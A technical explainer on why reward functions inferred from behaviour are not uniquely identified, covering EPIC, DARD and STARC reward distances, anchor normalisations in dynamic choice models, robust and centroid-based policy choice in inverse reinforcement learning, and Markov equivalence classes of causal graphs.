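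Here A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. DARD's last step is the same as EPIC's.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that the final term can still involve an impossible step, since S″ follows s′ and may be unreachable from S′. They construct an environment of three states in a cycle, where both actions always lead to the next state. Two rewards are zero for all possible steps and differ only for impossible ones, so every policy gets zero reward under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive. They add that the difference between DARD's output and its input may not be a shaping term, and that applying the formula a second time can change the result. Strictly speaking, DARD's output is therefore not a canonical form, because it may lie outside the class it is meant to represent.

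### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances whose canonical forms must remove successor redistribution as well as shaping. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping. The easiest STARC form to compute uses the value function V of some fixed policy π under the reward in question:

c(r)(s,a,s′) = Σ p(s″|s,a) [ r(s,a,s″) + γV(s″) ] − V(s), summed over the next states s″.

This is the advantage of taking action a over following π, and neither shaping nor redistribution changes it. Any policy can serve as π, including one the agent would never follow.

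Let π flip a fair coin between drifting and seeking, and let the world model be M. The value of π under the original reward is 0.429 in the hall and 1.381 at the dock. Under the shaped copy it is 0.429 and −0.619, lower at the dock by the potential of 2. For drifting in the hall, which leads to the dock with probability 0.4, the calculations are

original: 0 + ½(0.4 × 1.381 + 0.6 × 0.429) − 0.429 = −0.024

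shaped: 0.4 + ½(0.4 × (−0.619) + 0.6 × 0.429) − 0.429 = −0.024.

The other three entries agree in the same way.

| Place and action | Original, average reward | Shaped, average reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, drift | 0 | 0.4 | −0.024 |
| Hall, seek | 0 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| Dock, drift | 1 | −0.8 | −0.071 |
| Dock, seek | 1 | −0.5 | 0.071 |

The redistributed reward from the previous section, with its −3 and 2 for drifting in the hall, also has this canonical form. Its EPIC distance from the original, with uniform sampling, is about 0.80. Both results are reasonable because the redistributed reward is equivalent to the original in M but not in N. EPIC is meant to work without knowledge of the dynamics, so it has to distinguish rewards that are equivalent in only one environment.

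A different π would give a different canonical form. If π always seeks, the four entries are −0.05, 0, −0.15 and 0. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also describe a canonical form that needs no policy, which is the reward with the smallest norm in its equivalence class. They prove that it exists and is unique for any weighted L2 norm (the square root of a weighted sum of squared rewards). The rewards equivalent to zero form a linear subspace. Any reward splits uniquely into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it, and equivalent rewards share the second part. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding any nonzero reward from the subspace to the shared part increases the norm, so the shared part is the smallest member of the class.

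For the robot, weighting each squared reward by the probability of its transition gives a minimal form of about −0.029, 0.018, −0.065 and 0.076. Its weighted sum of squares is 0.0112, slightly below the 0.0113 for the form in the table. Other weights would select a different member of the equivalence class. A small norm is not evidence that the robot has this reward.

STARC finishes by dividing each canonical reward by its norm and measuring the distance between the results. For example, we can compare the robot's reward for being at the dock with a reward that gives 1 for seeking and 0 otherwise. With the coin-flipping policy, the canonical form of the second reward is 0.5 for seeking and −0.5 for drifting in both places. If we use the L2 norm for both steps, the distance between the two rewards is 0.46, while opposite rewards are 2 apart. Always seeking is optimal under both rewards, but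 the dock reward makes seeking three times as important at the dock as in the hall, and the other makes it equally important in both. An observer who records only the robot's best actions cannot compute the canonical form of its reward, because rewards with many different canonical forms would fit the record.

### What a small distance guarantees

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For other pairs, it limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under r₁, and suppose that r₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

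J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(r₁,r₂).

The left side is the loss, measured by r₁, from switching to a policy with a higher return under r₂. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound is proportional to this difference. The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the two rewards.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies that r₂ ranks this way, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(r₁,r₂), where L is another positive constant. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any two distances that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions.

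Gleave and colleagues had already proved an upper bound for EPIC, but it scales with the overall size of the reward function. A reward function can have very large values even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same, so an agent could lose nearly all of the difference between them without violating the bound. EPIC has no corresponding lower bound, because it can be positive for rewards that rank all policies identically.

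The difference also shows up in experiments. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778, DARD's was 0.782, and STARC's, with the policy-based form, was 0.856. Estimates in large environments need more care. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, although the true distance is zero. They think this happened because the estimate adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the shaped copy closest to the original and the negated reward furthest away.

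### Anchor actions

As described earlier, economists fix one action's reward in every state, which also picks a member of each class. The action whose reward is fixed is called the "anchor". The classic case is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats replacement as the anchor in this model because the cost of a new engine is part of the specification.

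The anchor makes the rest of the reward calculable. For a maximum-causal-entropy agent, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q for the anchor action a* gives

V(s) = r(s,a*) − λ log π(a*|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a*) V(s′).

If the analyst knows r(s,a*), V is the only unknown in the equation, which then has a unique solution. Adding λ log π(a|s) to V(s) gives the Q-value of every other action a, and subtracting the discounted future value from that Q-value gives the action's reward.

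*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises the anchor to a policy μ. The analyst chooses a number g(s) for each state and sets the average reward under μ in that state to g(s). If μ chooses uniformly and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero, as they do in the canonical column of the robot's table. The two agree because the advantages over a policy always average to zero under that policy, so the policy-based form in STARC is an anchor normalisation with μ = π and g = 0.

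The lecture note calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust, as noted earlier, consider it far from innocuous. They disagree about how the anchored value is to be used. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some reward under the maximum-entropy model, and the normalisation selects one reward from the resulting class. No behaviour can therefore contradict an anchor of zero, which makes it harmless as a label, but it needs outside support as a claim about the agent's actual reward. That support could be a known price, such as that of a new engine, or historical outcomes, which *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions are used in medical studies to measure rewards relative to standard care.

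Suppose an analyst assumes that the robot gets zero reward for seeking. The reward that fits M is then −0.05 for drifting in the hall and −0.15 for drifting at the dock. With β = 10, it exactly reproduces the Boltzmann-rational robot's seeking rates of 62% in the hall and 82% at the dock. It predicts the same rates in N, because it doesn't depend on where the robot ends up. But the real robot is rewarded for being at the dock, and in N it seeks 87% of the time in the hall and 72% at the dock.

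### A subsidy that turns into a tax

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, use a simulated firm that enters and leaves a market to show how much can go wrong. The firm pays an entry cost, then a fixed cost in each period it remains active, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Its profits also depend on demand, which may be high, medium or low. Data on entry costs and scrap values are rare, so researchers commonly set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model both ways and tried two subsidies that are identical under the true payoffs: a flat payment of 0.9 to each entrant and a 10% cut in the entry cost.

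| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, after a flat subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, after a 10% cut in entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The three sets of payoffs differ only by potential shaping. With the model's discount factor of 0.95, a potential of 10 for having been active in the previous period turns the true payoffs into the second column, and a potential of −110 turns them into the third. With no scrap value, the firm would have less reason to enter, so the estimated entry cost must be negative to explain the observed entries. Cutting a negative cost by 10% takes money away from the firm, so the model predicts less entry. With the fixed cost at zero,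 the estimated entry cost is so inflated that a 10% cut is worth more than 11, and the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave repeatedly.

### Predictions that survive any normalisation

In a fixed environment, two equivalent rewards that depend on state and action differ by a term of the form γ Σ p(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s). They predict the same behaviour after a change to the rewards or the environment if their difference still has this form. Adding the same known amount to both rewards doesn't affect the difference, and multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number only rescales Φ. But a percentage change to a single payoff rescales only part of the difference, and new transition probabilities no longer match the p in it, so after either change the two rewards can predict different behaviour.

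| Change | Do all equivalent rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add a stated amount to any payoff | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an option without changing the states or transitions | Yes |
| Change one payoff by a percentage | No, except in special cases |
| Give one group of agents another group's payoffs | Only under restrictive conditions |
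| Change the transition probabilities | Only under restrictive conditions |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only linear changes to payoffs that are safe whatever the transition probabilities are adding stated amounts, multiplying all payoffs by a common factor and shifting them all by a common level. Further assumptions can make more predictions safe. In the firm example, the analyst knows how profits depend on demand and the firm cannot influence demand, so all three models give the same prediction of how the firm would respond to a different pattern of demand. Predictions of welfare need stronger conditions than predictions of behaviour. Doubling all payoffs produces the same behaviour under every equivalent reward, but the firm's gain depends on the level of its value function, which shaping shifts.

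Predictions about even a flat subsidy can be unsafe when several agents interact. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a firm's best response depends on its rivals' choices much as it depends on the transition probabilities. A subsidy that changes what the rivals do therefore also changes the firm's environment. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the data determine only a small set of such predictions exactly, and study how far the data can narrow down the others.

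Gao calls a quantity "normalization-free" if it has the same value throughout each class, which makes it an invariant in the sense used here. He proves that a proper normalisation leaves the identified set of every quantity unchanged, so any apparent precision about a quantity that varies within a class comes from the normalisation. Percentages are especially misleading because they depend on where the scale puts zero. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. The claim that an agent values one outcome twice as much as another has the same problem if the zero point of its reward is a convention.

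Gao also warns about assumptions introduced after the normalisation. A prior or a smoothness condition is harmless only if it gives the same result for every member of a class. A preference for rewards with many zeros does not, because the robot's original reward is zero for every step that begins in the hall, while its canonical form in the table has no zeros.

Two audit reports with the same canonical form may both be wrong about the system's actual reward. Finding that reward takes another kind of evidence, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found when they studied American farmland. An earlier model of farmers' planting decisions had set part of the payoff from not planting crops to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this assumption using land resale prices as a direct measure of the value function, and rejected it. For land that had just been in crops, they estimated that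 switching to another use cost about $2,380 an acre on average. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they can predict opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

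## Which reward should be acted on when the environment changes?

Rewards that explain an expert's behaviour equally well in one environment can have different best policies in another. Someone who wants to reproduce that behaviour in the new environment therefore needs a rule for choosing one policy. The main rules guard against different mistakes, and all of them rest on assumptions that the expert's behaviour cannot confirm.

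### A choice that the old data cannot settle

Suppose that the robot always seeks in model M. The "dock reward", which gives 1 for each step that begins at the dock, explains this, and so does the "seeking reward", which gives 1 for each step spent seeking. An engineer then swaps the effects of the two commands, as in the earlier rewiring example. With γ = 1/2 and a start in the hall, the expected returns are:

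| Reward | Before, always seek | Before, always drift | After, always seek | After, always drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock reward | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Seeking reward | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the dock reward is the true one, a planner who keeps seeking after the change loses 0.14. If the seeking reward is the true one, a planner who switches to drifting loses 2. This comparison depends on a convention for scaling the rewards, because a reward of 100 for being at the dock would explain the old behaviour just as well and would raise the first loss to about 14.

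A new discount factor can cause the same trouble. Skalse and Abate prove that if the data can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, a learned reward may fail under any other discount factor, however close to the old one. The only exception is an environment where the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Shaping under the old discount factor, γ₁, equals shaping under the new one, γ₂, plus an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for reaching s′. If Φ is large enough, this extra reward outweighs the original reward.

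If new constraints forbid the expert's policy, rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour can also lead to different policies, because optimal behaviour shows which policy is best but not which is second best.

### Three objectives

Let R be the set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, and V′(π; r) the return of policy π in the new environment under reward r. The loss from using π if r is the true reward is

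L(π, r) = max V′(π̃; r) − V′(π; r), with the maximum over all policies π̃ that the constraints allow.

The planner wants a small loss under the expert's true reward, but knows only that this reward is in R. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods by what they minimise instead:

| Approach | Quantity that the chosen policy π minimises |
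|---|---|
| Best case | The smallest L(π, r) for any r in R |
| Worst case | The largest L(π, r) for any r in a bounded part of R |
| Average case | ∫ w(r) L(π, r) dr over R, where w is a prior weight |

### Any compatible reward

The best-case objective is zero for every policy that is optimal under at least one compatible reward, so the planner can use whichever reward an algorithm returns. This takes little computation, and it works perfectly if the algorithm returns the true reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general argument for planning with rewards: a slight change in an environment's noise can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function remains valid. But this argument applies to the expert's true reward, and a compatible reward may differ from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues,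 2026) points out that a solver may even return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

Maximum margin avoids that outcome. In Ng and Russell's version, described earlier, the planner chooses the compatible reward that maximises

Σ [ Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a) ], summed over states s, with the inner maximum over actions a other than the expert's action π(s),

subject to a limit on the size of the rewards. The margin is useful for imitation because the expert's policy stays best even if the planner's estimates are slightly wrong. Lazzati and Metelli call it a heuristic, since this justification does not extend to new environments. For the robot, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest margin comes from a reward of 1 for seeking and −1 for drifting, so the planner keeps seeking after the rewiring. If rewards may depend only on place, the same rule selects 1 for the dock and −1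 for the hall, and the planner drifts.

Maximum-entropy methods choose r to maximise the average of log π_r(a|s) over the expert's steps, where π_r is the maximum-causal-entropy policy for r. They are attractive because they tolerate mistakes and assume no more regularity in the expert's behaviour than the data require. However, the entropy measures uncertainty about actions, not about rewards. All the shaped versions of a reward fit equally well, so which one the algorithm returns depends on its starting point or an added penalty. The experiments in *BC-IRL* show that rewards learned this way overfit the demonstrations and give poor guidance in states that the demonstrations do not cover. Kim and colleagues show another weakness when the data come from several imperfect demonstrators. They construct cases in which the ideal expert's policy is nearly optimal under every compatible reward,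 but falls short of optimal by a fixed amount under the maximum-entropy estimate.

### The smallest worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that planners who pick an arbitrary compatible reward have no reason to expect a good result and no estimate of how bad it could be. They propose choosing the policy whose largest possible loss across the compatible rewards is smallest. This gives the planner an upper limit on the true loss, provided the true reward is among them. If the limit is too high for safe use, the planner should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

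This is the natural choice when one bad outcome would be intolerable and nobody can defend a prior. But it can be very cautious, because a single far-fetched reward may determine the policy. Lazzati and Metelli's later paper on centroids adds that the optimisation is hard in general, and that the choice of bounds on R introduces a bias that nobody has measured. The bounds matter a lot in the robot example. If the only candidates were the two rewards in the table, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss would seek almost all the time. If the dock reward were 100 times larger, that policy would mostly drift.

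### The smallest average loss

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, puts a prior on rewards and uses the expert's behaviour to update it. If the prior reflects real knowledge, the policy with the smallest average loss is the best bet available. It is also easy to find once the planner has the average reward. In the average-case objective, the term max V′(π̃; r) doesn't depend on π, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average of V′(π; r). Returns are linear in the reward, which gives

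∫ w(r) V′(π; r) dr = V′(π; r̄), where r̄ = ∫ w(r) r dr.

The planner therefore only has to solve an ordinary planning problem with the single reward r̄. If w is uniform over a region, r̄ is proportional to the region's centroid. With equal weights on the two rewards in the table, r̄ gives 1/2 for being at the dock and 1/2 for seeking, and the best policy after the rewiring is to keep seeking.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because they consider the best-case approach too optimistic and the worst-case approach too conservative. They ask which prior to use when the planner has no knowledge beyond the demonstrations.

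### Why a uniform prior on rewards is not neutral

R is unbounded, because multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves an optimal expert's behaviour unchanged. A prior therefore cannot be uniform over the whole of R, since its integral would diverge. The worst-case rule also cannot choose between policies over the whole of R. In the robot example, the loss from any policy that ever drifts grows without limit as the seeking reward grows. The loss from always seeking grows without limit as the dock reward grows, so every policy has an infinite worst-case loss.

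One remedy is to consider only rewards whose entries all lie between −1 and 1 and weight them equally, a prior that Ramachandran and Amir proposed. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies over others. In a restated version of their example, a robot in a hall can stay there or move permanently to a workshop, where it does job A or job B at every step. The discount factor γ is close enough to 1 that only the long-run reward matters. Under this prior, the rewards for staying, job A and job B are equally likely to be the largest.

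| Policy in the hall and in the workshop | When it is optimal | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, job A | Staying beats A, and A beats B | 1/6 |
| Stay, job B | Staying beats B, and B beats A | 1/6 |
| Move, job A | A is the best of the three | 1/3 |
| Move, job B | B is the best of the three | 1/3 |

The cube has four dimensions and a volume of 16, so an even split would give each policy a volume of 4, but "Stay, job A" gets only 8/3. Moving has an advantage before anyone has observed the expert, because the workshop offers two chances of a high reward and the hall offers one.

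The cube also favours some policies when the expert makes softmax choices. With one state, two actions and λ = 1, a policy fixes the difference between the two rewards at the log-odds of its choices. The larger this difference, the shorter the line of compatible rewards inside the cube. Each reward can vary by 2 along this line for a 50–50 policy, but by only 2 − log 2, or about 1.31, for a policy that chooses one action a third of the time.

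In the cube's favour, Lazzati and Metelli prove that it treats all deterministic policies equally on average if the transition probabilities are also drawn at random, but the bias appears once the environment is fixed.

### Lazzati and Metelli's priors and centroids

Their solution is to put bounds on values and advantages instead of rewards. If a deterministic policy π is optimal in every state, each compatible reward has the form

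r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) + A(s,a),

where V is the optimal value function, and A is zero for the expert's action and at most zero for the others. The values and advantages therefore act as coordinates for the compatible rewards. Converting these coordinates into rewards multiplies volumes by D(π) = |det(I − γP_π)|, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. This factor differs between policies, and Lazzati and Metelli cancel it by adjusting the bounds. With n states and k actions, they require

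|V(s)| ≤ C₁ D(π)^(−1/n) and |A(s,a)| ≤ C₂.

The volume for each policy is then (2C₁)ⁿ C₂^(n(k−1)), which doesn't depend on π. In the workshop example, each of the four policies has a quarter of the total volume. For softmax experts, the multiplying factor is already the same for all policies, so fixed bounds on V and A are enough if they are wide enough to include the rarest actions.

The centroid for an optimal expert follows directly. V ranges evenly over positive and negative numbers, so it averages to zero. In a state that the expert visited, the advantage of the expert's action is 0 and the advantage of any other action averages −C₂/2. In an unvisited state, each of the k actions is equally likely to be the best one, so the average is −(C₂/2)(k − 1)/k for all of them. Adding C₂/2 and dividing by C₂/2 gives

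- 1 for the expert's action in a visited state
- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/k for every action in an unvisited state.

Planning with this reward gives the policy that Lazzati and Metelli call "average". It has the smallest average loss, and does not mix the action probabilities of the policies that individual rewards would produce. In the original environment, it is optimal under the expert's true reward.

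For a maximum-causal-entropy expert who visits every state, the values again average to zero and the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale. This reward favors the actions the expert was already likely to take. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" had already shown that it can cause errors in new environments. One reason is that the best reward available in a state depends on how consistently the expert chose one action there. If the expert's most common action has probability 0.5 in one state and 0.9 in another, the best available rewards are −0.69 and −0.11, so a planner has an incentive to go to the second state even if the expert never preferred it.

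Estimating the centroids takes few demonstrations. For a deterministic expert who visits m states, let q be the probability that one demonstration includes the least-visited of them. If each demonstration has at least as many steps as the environment has states, then log(m/δ)/q demonstrations recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. With m = 20, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 60 demonstrations are enough. For softmax experts, the number needed also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and with the rarity of the expert's least common action.

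Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on 10 × 10 grids where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new grid, each movement command sent the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs a constraint blocked off certain cells. Planning with the centroid produced an agent that returned to cells the expert had visited and repeated the expert's commands there. This was close to the policy that best matched the expert's frequencies of states and actions, except that the centroid treats all visited cells alike. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent settled for visited cells on the near side of an obstacle, and with 0.99 it went around. Copying the expert's policy directly produced behaviour that Lazzati and Metelli call "quite meaningless", and planning with a randomly drawn compatible reward produced a policy that bore little relation to the expert's. The simulations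 did not specify a true reward, so they cannot show how much the expert would lose under any of these policies.

### How much the prior decides

In the simplest case, where an optimal expert visited every state and there are no new constraints, Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid reproduces the expert's old policy in every new environment. Repeating the expert's actions earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so the robot would keep seeking after the rewiring, even if it had only ever done so to reach the dock. In this case, the method loses the advantage that rewards were supposed to have over policies.

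This recommendation depends on how the prior spreads its weight over the rewards that share the expert's policy, and demonstrations in the old environment provide no evidence about how to spread it. The recommendation does not depend on treating policies equally. Lazzati and Metelli also show that unequal prior weights on the policies would leave the centroid unchanged in visited states, because policies that contradict the demonstrations drop out of the average.

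In the workshop example, two priors can lead to opposite actions. Suppose the expert moves to the workshop and does job A. Under the uniform prior on the cube, the average compatible reward is 0.5 for job A, 0 for moving, and −0.25 for staying and for job B. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid is 1 for moving and for job A, and 0 for the other two. If the commands "stay" and "move" now swap effects, a patient planner uses "stay" to reach the workshop under the first reward, but repeats "move" and remains in the hall under the second. The cube limits the reward for moving to 1, so a patient expert must have moved for the sake of job A. Under Lazzati and Metelli's prior, that reward can grow with the agent's patience, so the expert may simply have liked moving.

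The centroid is a canonical form only relative to both a prior and a permitted form of the reward. If the robot's reward may depend only on place, for example, every reward that makes seeking strictly better than drifting in M is higher at the dock than in the hall. Any average of these rewards is also higher at the dock, so the planner drifts after the rewiring.

A prior that treats policies equally in the old environment need not do so in the new one. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which two policies have equal weight in the old environment but, if advantages can be as low as −1, shares of about 40% and 60% in the new one. Even a prior that treated policies equally in both environments could still lead to a policy that performs poorly under the expert's actual reward.

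Lazzati and Metelli reply that some criterion is unavoidable when no further data or structural knowledge is available. They describe their prior as a mathematical tool for defining a reasonable objective, and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it. Their reply is a good argument for stating the criterion openly, but it doesn't show that their prior is better than the cube or than assuming that the robot cares only about places.

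More data, when available, usually help more than a better prior. A second environment can determine the reward, as described earlier, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which even a reward learned from one expert transfers when the transition probabilities change slightly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. Their method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

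### Acting on a reward and reporting one

A planner has to choose a policy, but someone reporting what an agent wants can give a set of possible rewards. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli measure the two tasks by different losses. For planning, the loss is the return lost by following the chosen policy in the new environment. For learning a reward, it can be the distance between the reported reward and the true one. The reported reward with the smallest worst-case error is then the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the candidates, and this centre may not be a candidate. If the dock reward and the seeking reward were the only candidates, the centre would be their average, which would misdescribe the robot's goal whichever reward was the true one.

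At the scales the table gives for the two rewards, continuing to seek after the rewiring is sensible because it risks a loss of 0.14 to avoid a loss of 2. This doesn't show that seeking is the robot's goal. For every deterministic expert observed in every state, the centroid assigns 1 to the action the expert took and 0 to every other action, so an auditor who reported the centroid as the agent's goal would only be restating what the agent did.

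## How does causal inference represent models that the data cannot separate?

Several causal models often predict the same data. Many researchers report these models as a single graph that leaves unspecified whatever differs between them. A reader can then see which causal claims the data support and which still need an experiment.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of mechanisms. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from observed variables, background variables that come from outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each observed variable:

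v ← f(parents of v, background variables).

The parents of v are the other observed variables that v's mechanism uses. A causal graph has an arrow from each parent to v. We assume the usual case, in which following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This can differ sharply from observing X = x. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors give a drug mostly to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one.

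### Markov equivalence

Suppose that a log records three events for the robot's building: whether a chime sounded in a given hour (A), whether the robot docked (B) and whether a light came on (C). The log doesn't show their order. Each event happens in half of all hours. The chime and the light each occur in 80% of the hours with a docking and 20% of the hours without one, and they are independent of each other given B, that is, once we know whether the robot docked. Here are four possible explanations:

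| Graph | Story | Independence of chime and light |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | The chime summons the robot, and docking turns on the light | Only given B |
| A ← B ← C | The light summons the robot, and docking sounds the chime | Only given B |
| A ← B → C | The robot docks unprompted and sets off both | Only given B |
| A → B ← C | The chime and the light each summon the robot | Only if B is ignored |

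Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, call two graphs equivalent if each can reproduce every probability distribution that the other can produce. By Bayes' rule,

P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b) = P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b) = P(c) P(b|c) P(a|b),

so the graphs in the first three rows are equivalent. The graph A → B ← C needs P(b|a,c), which the other graphs' parameters do not supply, and it makes the chime and the light independent overall. In the log they are not, because the light comes on in 68% of hours with a chime and 32% of hours without one.

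Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs of any size imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them. A collider is a variable that two arrows point to, such as B in A → B ← C, and it is unshielded if the two variables those arrows come from are not adjacent.

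Both features can be detected in the data. Two variables that are not adjacent become independent when their parents are held fixed, whereas adjacent variables remain dependent whichever other variables are held fixed. If A and C are not adjacent but both are adjacent to B, then B is a collider exactly when no set of variables that makes A and C independent when held fixed contains B. Adjacencies and unshielded colliders are therefore the same in every model in the class, while the direction of any other arrow may or may not be.

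### Which experiment would tell the stories apart?

Suppose that an engineer carries the robot to the dock. This intervention removes the mechanism for B and leaves the others in place:

| Graph | Chance of a chime | Chance of the light |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A ← B ← C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A ← B → C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Repeating this over many hours would identify the right graph. Sounding the chime by hand is less useful because it cannot distinguish between two of the graphs. If the chime summons the robot, the chance of docking rises to 0.8, but under both of the other graphs it stays at 0.5.

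*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives a criterion that predicts this without calculation. For each intervention, we add a new variable to the graph with an arrow into whatever the intervention changes, then compare adjacencies and unshielded colliders as before. An arrow into B creates a collider with A in the first graph, a collider with C in the second and no collider in the third, so the intervention separates all three. An arrow into A creates a collider with B in the second and third graphs but not in the first, so that intervention doesn't separate the second from the third.

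### The essential graph

Before anyone runs an experiment, the analyst can summarise the class as A – B – C, with plain lines in place of arrows. This kind of summary has an arrow where every member of the class has that arrow, and a line where the direction varies between members. Verma and Pearl call it a completed pattern. It is also called a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) or an essential graph, the term that Andersson, Madigan and Perlman (1997) use in *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Acyclic Digraphs*.

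The shared arrows can include some outside the unshielded colliders. Suppose an app sends the operator one message, on average, for each chime, docking and light, and let D be the number of messages in an hour. D is adjacent to the other three variables. The chime and the light are not adjacent, so A → D ← C is an unshielded collider and those two arrows are fixed. The other three edges can be directed in eight ways. Three of these create a cycle and two create a new unshielded collider at B. The remaining three are the original stories, each with the arrow B → D. Andersson and colleagues work through a class of this shape, whose essential graph has arrows into D from A, B and C, and undirected lines from B to A and C.

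The essential graph of an equivalence class is the smallest graph that contains every member, counting a line as an arrow in both directions. Like the interval of chances for the cautious gambler's coin, it contains every possibility in its class. It is a canonical representative, but it belongs to the class only if it has no lines. Readers are therefore unlikely to mistake A – B – C for a fully specified causal graph, whereas a canonical reward function looks like any other reward function.

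The directions of the lines cannot be chosen independently. A – B – C has four possible orientations, but one, A → B ← C, is outside the class. A valid orientation must not create a cycle or a new unshielded collider.

Choosing a single member of a class is risky even for an analyst who only wants to compare hypotheses. Andersson and colleagues warn that methods which treat equivalent graphs as separate models repeat the same computations and make it hard to set sensible prior weights. There are 25 acyclic graphs on three labelled variables, in 11 classes. A uniform prior on graphs gives the class A – B – C a weight of 3/25 and A → B ← C a weight of 1/25, which makes the first class three times as probable as the second. The imbalance grows with the number of variables. With 10 variables, the class of graphs in which every pair is adjacent has 10! members, about 3.6 million. The uniform prior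 on the cube of rewards had the same kind of bias.

To find an essential graph from data, Verma and Pearl's algorithm joins every pair of variables that no set of the others can separate. It then adds the unshielded colliders, and finally any other arrows that these force. The algorithm assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. It also relies on statistical tests, which can suggest contradictory colliders when the sample is limited. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) describes how the estimated graph can then depend on the order of the tests. A line in the graph stands for ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, and does not indicate errors from small samples.

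### Effects across a whole class

Essential graphs can also help analysts estimate causal effects. Maathuis and colleagues wanted to know which genes affect vitamin B₂ production in a bacterium, but had only observational data. They assumed faithfulness, normally distributed variables and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the effect of X on Y in a given graph is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the parents of X, or zero if Y is itself a parent of X. They computed this effect for every graph in the equivalence class.

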